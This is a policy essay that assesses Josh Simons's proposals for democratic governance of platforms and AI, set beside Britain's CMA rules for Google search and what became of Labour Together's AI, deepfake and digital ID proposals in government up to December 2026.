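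Aytac, who thinks the paper's treatment of citizen councils is too brief, proposes a stronger version. A randomly selected Citizen Board of Governance would sit within each company's corporate structure and make binding decisions about its algorithms. It could recruit its own experts and hold adversarial proceedings, so citizens wouldn't have to rely on the company's engineers. Lobbyists can't easily influence a random draw, and members can't seek re-election. But voters can't remove the members, and the political theorist Cristina Lafont makes a similar objection to giving such bodies power over policy.

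### Break-up, innovation and free speech

The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, wants to both break up the companies and regulate them. Simons and Ghosh would also use competition law, lowering the burden of proof in antitrust cases and presuming that acquisitions by dominant platforms harm competition unless the companies show otherwise. They call the choice between antitrust and utility regulation a false one, because more competition wouldn't determine how a feed should treat hate speech or political advertising.

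Aytac is more hostile to breaking up the companies, arguing that a social network is valuable as a public forum partly because so many people use it. This is a good argument against splitting up Facebook's network, but a much weaker one against separating Facebook from Instagram, since each would keep its own users. Aytac also rejects letting people buy their own ranking algorithms, because although this would disperse the companies' power, it might leave citizens without a common debate.

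In the CJR article, the writer Cory Doctorow, discussing platform regulation in general, raises the concern that expensive rules can hurt innovation by protecting monopolies, because only big companies can afford to follow them. Simons says in the same article that innovation is good but creates new concentrations of power, which doesn't answer Doctorow's concern. A better reply is that utility duties would apply only to the dominant companies, so a small rival wouldn't bear the cost, though it might still have a reason to stay small.

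The comparison with a newspaper editor also makes a free-speech objection harder to avoid. If ranking posts is a kind of editing, a law requiring citizen juries looks a bit like letting a jury choose a newspaper's front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. The court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave, so rules on pure engagement ranking might survive a legal challenge more easily than rules on misinformation.

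Simons and Ghosh point to the Radio Act of 1927, which gave broadcasters licences on condition that they served the public interest. But the government was sharing out a limited number of frequencies, and there is no similar limit on websites. I think this is the most serious practical obstacle to the proposal in the United States.

### Can democracy come before capitalism?

Lily Hu, who reviewed the book in Boston Review, agrees with Simons about the political stakes of infrastructural power but doubts that his remedies are strong enough. Simons wants democracy to come before capitalism. Hu replies that the profit-driven economy keeps frustrating regulation, and that firewalls and assemblies may not change this. She expects that people would first have to fight for the power to put their decisions into practice.

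Klikauer makes a blunter complaint from the left. He calls the utility proposal sensible, but mocks the discovery, some 160 years after Marx, that Google and Facebook are monopolies, and accuses Simons of the liberal habit of thinking that regulation will make capitalism fine. He also describes the plan as regulation by the state, which misses Simons's reason for wanting *democratic* utilities, so Hu's version of the criticism is more useful.

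Hu has a point about the firewall in particular. Digital advertising brought in more than 98% of Facebook's revenue when Simons and Ghosh were writing, so a firewall that really changed the feed could be very expensive for the company. Simons later complained that Meta put engagement and revenue ahead of his team's advice, which gives little reason to expect cooperation. In the paper, he answers in general terms that public institutions must assert power over private companies, but he doesn't explain how citizens would win the political fight to create those institutions.

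### Google's special duties in Britain

Britain has adopted something like the paper's duties of non-discrimination and transparency through competition law. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, according to its 2026 consultation on new rules. Google handles 90% of general searches in the UK, according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. The status allows the CMA to write rules for Google alone, known as conduct requirements.

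The regulator has imposed three conduct requirements so far. On 3 June 2026 it ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over how generative AI uses their search content, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It added requirements on fair ranking and data portability on 17 June, according to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*. A fourth, on making it easier to choose another search engine, was still undecided on 26 October, when the regulator published responses to its revised proposal, according to the CMA's *Google’s general search services* (2026).

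The fair ranking rule is the closest to Simons's concerns. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" and be transparent about how it does so. Google must also give notice before significant changes (Southern, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*, 2026). This shows that a government can place special duties on one company's ranking system without taking it over.

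But a similar rule for the news feed in the illustration might well allow comments to count five times as much, because the same formula would apply to every publisher. The regulator can impose rules only to secure fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and a ranking can satisfy all three while making public debate worse. Citizens can respond to a consultation, but no citizens' jury helps decide what Google should count as a good result.

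In a reply to the regulator in March, Google (2026) said that its systems show the most relevant and highest-quality results and give its own products no special treatment. Simons would say that "relevant" and "highest-quality" are the judgements in dispute. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) raised the concern that the proposed rules wouldn't address the causes of Google's market power. Both criticisms could be right, and a few months is too short to judge the rules by their effects.

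### Does the argument apply to AI assistants?

The book barely covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Simons published it in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release.

An AI assistant writes an answer instead of ranking a list. The language model behind it does predict which words should come next, but it has no single weight on comments that a jury could question. Its designers still make choices that people could reasonably dispute, such as which answers to reward in training and which requests to refuse. Simons's claim that design is political therefore easily applies to assistants too.

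The claim about infrastructural power would apply to AI assistants at least as strongly as it does to search if most citizens got their news through one or two of them and couldn't easily switch. It is weaker where several companies offer close substitutes.

The jury process would also need some changes to cover AI assistants. A jury can look at which posts a feed promoted, but an assistant's answers are private and vary with the wording of the question. Jurors would have to rely on test questions or samples of real conversations, which users may not want to share.

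Britain's rules already cover some AI-generated answers. The fair ranking proposal covered Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put generated answers into search, according to SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK*. The October 2025 designation left out Google's Gemini assistant. That boundary is reasonable for a rule about search, but a person can ask the same question in Gemini or in search.

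*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt, 2025) considers assistants that also act on a user's behalf. It warns that agents run by platform companies would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave a platform. It argues that people should control their own agents, which would require public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

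This would give each person more control over an assistant, whereas Simons would give citizens a collective say over the company that runs it. Individual control seems better for booking a train, because nobody else needs a say in the journey. The case for deciding some things together is stronger for news, where individual control could produce the fragmentation that Aytac fears from personal ranking algorithms.

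## Labour Together's AI proposals and their fate in government, 2022–2026

In November 2023, ten months after Simons published the book, Labour Together published a report on AI under his direction, Middleton and Innes's *AI-pocalypse?*. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, was hosting a summit at Bletchley Park on the most extreme risks from AI. The report answered the question in its title with a "No" and accused Sunak of worrying about the distant future while overlooking what technology was already doing to British workers and public services. It proposed neither an AI Equality Act nor democratic utilities.

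### What voters told Labour Together

Emily Middleton and Kirsty Innes relied heavily on a Labour Together poll.

| Subject | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| See more opportunity than risk in new technologies / the reverse | 53% / 10% |
| More excited than concerned about AI / the reverse | 11% / 46% |
| Worry that AI will spread misinformation | 82% |
| Worry about job losses | 73% |
| Worry about AI monitoring or controlling people at work | 72% |
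| Support AI to predict hospital admissions and manage beds | 69% |
| Support AI to uncover benefit fraud | 65% |
| Trust the NHS with their data | 64% |
| Trust central government with their data | 39% |

People polled liked technology but were wary of AI. They viewed AI more favourably when asked about a particular use, and for every use tested, perceived usefulness outweighed concern.

The poll is weaker support for the "No" in the title. Existential risk was the public's fourth-biggest concern, so plenty of people evidently worried about it. A poll also shows only what voters fear. A party needs to know that before an election, but a risk that voters fear less isn't necessarily smaller.

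Simons's book suggests another objection, that the questions about particular uses leave out the hard part, which is choosing the threshold for flagging a claim. Suppose the benefits department runs a fraud tool over a million claims, of which 3% are fraudulent. If the tool catches 60% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it flags 18,000 fraudulent claims and 48,500 honest ones, so almost three-quarters of its flags are wrong. These numbers are invented, but somebody has to set a real threshold, and a respondent who likes the idea of catching fraudsters hasn't agreed to any particular one.

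Middleton and Innes were concerned about inequality, and cited research warning that automation could hit some regions and groups harder than others, as well as evidence of bias in the public sector's use of AI. But they finished with four questions for a Labour government, on building digital teams, earning trust over data, teaching digital skills and spreading the economic benefits to towns and regions. None is about who should decide what a predictive tool is for. They promised to talk to citizens and activists as well as technologists and entrepreneurs, but that would not give citizens a share in the decision.

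The question about digital teams had the clearest sequel. After Labour won the election in July 2024, it set up a "digital centre" in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Middleton joined the department as a director general to work on its design. She had moved from Labour Together into government and continued to work on how the state builds digital services, which is not the subject of Simons's book.

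### The ban on nudification tools

Labour Together's early 2024 paper on deepfakes was more specific. It called for a ban on nudification tools, which turn photos of real people into fake nude images. It also proposed duties on AI developers and web hosts, and a cross-party pledge on the use of deepfakes in elections. Under the proposals, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would fine web companies and search engines that didn't take reasonable steps to prevent "harmful deepfakes", according to The Christian Institute's *Labour think tank backs ban on AI ‘nudification’ software*. Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, said Labour would consider the proposal.

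The party's 2024 manifesto instead promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, as the law firm Howard Kennedy notes. Such a ban punishes the person who makes the picture, while a ban on nudification tools punishes whoever makes or supplies the software, even if the police never find a particular user.

Britain now has both offences. Creating or requesting such images without consent has been an offence since February 2026, according to *Image-Based Abuse Petition Delivered to 10 Downing Street* (McGlynn, 2026). In December 2025 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, announced the offence aimed at the tools that make them. The Home Office published police guidance on that offence in October 2026. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) covers four new sections of the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

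Labour Together could claim credit for the ban, which it proposed nearly two years before Kendall announced it, but others have at least as good a claim. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025) credits months of campaigning by the foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, and by others. The foundation also had evidence of harm. In the first nine months of 2025, children sent its helpline 846 reports that it confirmed as abuse imagery, 161 of which involved faked or altered pictures. McGlynn, a law professor who campaigned for the creation offence, credits years of cross-party work led by the peer Charlotte Owen. The policy was also popular. In a poll for a Christian charity around the time of the Labour Together paper, 79% of British adults supported a ban and 5% opposed it.

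A nudification ban also avoids the problem that most interests Simons. Kerry Smith, the foundation's chief executive, said these apps "have no reason to exist as a product", and it is hard to disagree, so there is no need for a citizens' jury to weigh their benefits. A general image generator is a harder case because its developer has to decide how many innocent requests to refuse to stop one that is abusive. Labour Together's proposed duty to take reasonable steps would have raised that question, whereas the offences deal mainly with software whose purpose is already clear.

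Deepfakes remained an unresolved issue after the election pledge. PoliticsHome reported that by late 2025 about six MPs from different parties and some peers were preparing amendments on deepfakes for an expected elections bill. They thought existing law couldn't cope with how quickly fakes spread.

### Digital ID and Simons as a minister

In June 2025, after Simons had left for Parliament, Labour Together published its best-known technology paper. It proposed a "BritCard", a mandatory digital credential that people would keep on their phones and that employers and landlords would check. Starmer announced a national digital ID scheme that September. According to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Josh Simons to lead digital ID scheme* (2026), the announcement surprised many people, partly because the government had given no sign of planning such a scheme.

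The policy came as a surprise and no manifesto promise explains it, so Labour Together's influence is more plausible here than on nudification. That influence would also fit with the appointment of Innes, who had run Labour Together's technology policy, as a special adviser to Kendall around the time of the announcement.

But the idea was much older than the paper. Innes had worked at the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, which had campaigned for digital ID for years. Labour Together said in a memo listed in its *Reports & Insights* that it had "long supported" the concept. Critics of digital ID often bring up the Blair institute's biggest funder, Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle. His funding is a reason to ask about commercial interests, but it isn't evidence that he had any part in the BritCard paper.

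Simons became a junior Cabinet Office minister on 7 September 2025 and took on a second post in the technology department on 9 January 2026, according to the government's biography, *Josh Simons MP*. His new job was to support the senior ministers responsible for digital ID. In the Commons on 15 January, he said the first aim was to make the state "work better for ordinary working people" (Hansard, *Digital ID*, 2026). He promised that every citizen who wanted a free digital ID would have one by the end of the Parliament. In written answers listed by TheyWorkForYou, he also said that checks would be digital and mandatory, which meant that people who declined the ID would still have to go through the check it was meant to make easier.

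Simons's earlier work shows in these answers. He told MPs that digital ID was "all about data", which would matter even more in an age of AI, and recalled a saying from his time in the field, "garbage in, garbage out". He promised to build the system in a way that earned citizens' trust, as Estonia had. He had also kept up his interest in platforms as a backbencher, and in October 2024 he called Westminster's reliance on Elon Musk's X "totally wrong".

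Digital ID confirms who somebody is and predicts nothing about them. But a common identity makes it easier to join up records from different departments, and a predictive tool like Allegheny County's needs joined-up records. Simons insisted in December 2025 that ministers were not planning a new central database, according to Biometric Update's *UK PM appointing MP Josh Simons lead for national digital ID*. This was a reasonable answer to the fear of a single file on everybody, but departments can share data without a central database.

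He also told MPs that the scheme would give people "more control over their data", according to Westminster Brief. This means each person would control their own record, whereas in the book Simons wants citizens to decide together what institutions may do with such systems. The government did plan a public consultation on digital ID, but respondents would be commenting on a scheme that ministers had already chosen.

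Simons resigned on 28 February 2026, after reports that Labour Together had commissioned an investigation of journalists while he ran it. According to Markson's *Cabinet Office minister resigns* (2026), Starmer's ethics adviser found no basis for finding that Simons had breached the ministerial code. Simons wrote that staying on had become "a distraction from this government's important work" (*Dawn*, 2026).

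The digital ID scheme lasted less than five months after Simons's departure. In May, he gave up his seat in Makerfield so that Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, could return to Parliament and seek the Labour leadership. Burnham won, and dropped the scheme two days before becoming prime minister. A spokesperson said the time and money would go where they were most needed, "such as helping with the cost of living", according to AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Employers still have to check that workers have the right to work in Britain. The scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years, and nearly 3 million people had signed a petition against it, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026).

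In Labour Together's own 2023 poll, 64% of people thought it would help if the government never asked them for the same information twice. But 58% worried about departments sharing their data improperly without their knowledge, and more people distrusted central government with their data than trusted it. Middleton and Innes had concluded that careful work on trust had to come first, but Starmer announced the scheme before seeking the public's trust.

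### The missing law on frontier AI

The manifesto's other promise on AI was "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models. This seems to have come more from Kyle than from Labour Together's 2023 report. According to Dawood's November 2023 article, *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?*, Kyle was already planning to make developers of such "frontier" models report on their work, test it for safety and keep it secure. In the same article, Innes praised Labour for being "down to Earth" and not dwelling on "what might happen in 50 years' time". She wanted regulation that supported innovation, and suggested copying financial regulators' "sandboxes", where firms can try out products under supervision.

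In office, Labour focused first on growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 made fifty recommendations for building up and using AI, and Starmer accepted them. Jonathan Ashworth, a former shadow cabinet minister who had succeeded Simons at Labour Together, endorsed the plan the next day. In Labour Together's *AI can transform the UK*, he urged ministers to act as "insurgents" and put AI at the centre of every department. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth £47 billion annually over a decade.

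Ashworth asked for more in places, such as a full-time national AI adviser and serious spending on skills. He also wanted the government to be transparent and fair, and to make sure AI didn't worsen inequality, but he proposed no law or regulator to ensure this. He didn't mention the binding regulation that Labour had promised seven months earlier. Years of almost no economic growth are probably enough to explain the change of emphasis. Simons also made growth a priority, and had helped to found the Labour Growth Group of MPs.

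By early December 2026 the government had neither introduced a frontier AI bill nor set a timetable for one. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. British copyright law also wouldn't stop an American company from training a model in the US and selling access to it in Britain.

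Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a better argument in December, when he told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). American companies build most of these models and could release them elsewhere if British approval was slow or expensive. The argument is strongest against a licensing rule for frontier models. It hardly applies to the duties in Simons's book, most of which would fall on institutions that use predictive tools on people in Britain. A British bank, for example, couldn't avoid a duty to check its lending system by launching it elsewhere, because its customers are in Britain.

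Burnham has taken the extreme risks more seriously than Labour Together did in 2023. On 30 November he warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which people could always step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers would be open about risks and incidents, independent experts could check their work, and the technology would serve the public good.

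Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Critics consider this too slow. The day after the announcement, Khan (2026) said in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws." Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had told Dawood in 2023 that a technology is much harder to regulate once an economy depends on it.

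The government may still get some binding powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October it proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The bill had not passed by the end of November, and Burnham accepted that it didn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI. If it passes with the clause, Labour will have kept a small part of its manifesto promise.

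### The book's proposals beside the policies

| In the book | From Labour Together | From the government by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive duties to reduce inequality, under an AI Equality Act | General concern about unequal effects | Existing equality law and regulators | Absent |
| Regulators with access to the workings of dominant platforms | Reasonable steps against harmful deepfakes | A proposed power to inspect and test AI companies | Softened, and aimed at other harms |
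| Citizens helping to govern Facebook and Google | Talks with citizens and activists | Special rules for Google search, with consultation | Softened by Labour Together, absent in government |
| Constant public argument over what predictive tools are for | Polls on popular uses, then a call for speed | An action plan for expanding AI | Largely contradicted |

The closest match in form is between Simons's proposed AI Equality Act and Labour Together's deepfakes paper. The Act would require institutions to show reasonable efforts not to compound inequality, and the paper proposed requiring companies to take reasonable steps against harmful fakes. Under both, a company would have to act before anyone proved that it meant harm. But "reasonable steps" is a stock phrase in British regulation, so Labour Together could easily have taken it from there rather than from Simons.

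Google's special duties look more like the book's proposals than anything Labour Together proposed does. But the Competition and Markets Authority imposed them under a law that Parliament passed in May 2024, while Sunak was still prime minister.

The closest recent parallel to the AI Equality Act came from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September 2026 called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to each system's risks and stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators, Business Quarter reports. This reply has some substance, because equality law already applies to anyone who uses AI in Britain. But outside the public sector, that law mostly forbids discrimination and doesn't require companies to reduce inequality, which is the gap Simons wanted to fill.

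The last row of the table is the most awkward for Simons, because it concerns the book's main argument and not just a particular law. Ashworth wanted every department to adopt AI quickly and deal with fairness along the way. Simons argues that a department makes a political choice when it decides what its tool will predict. Burnham comes closer to Simons when he says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI, but he leaves checking to experts and decisions to ministers. Simons wanted citizens to take part as well, partly because he didn't think ministers should have that much power over what people read.
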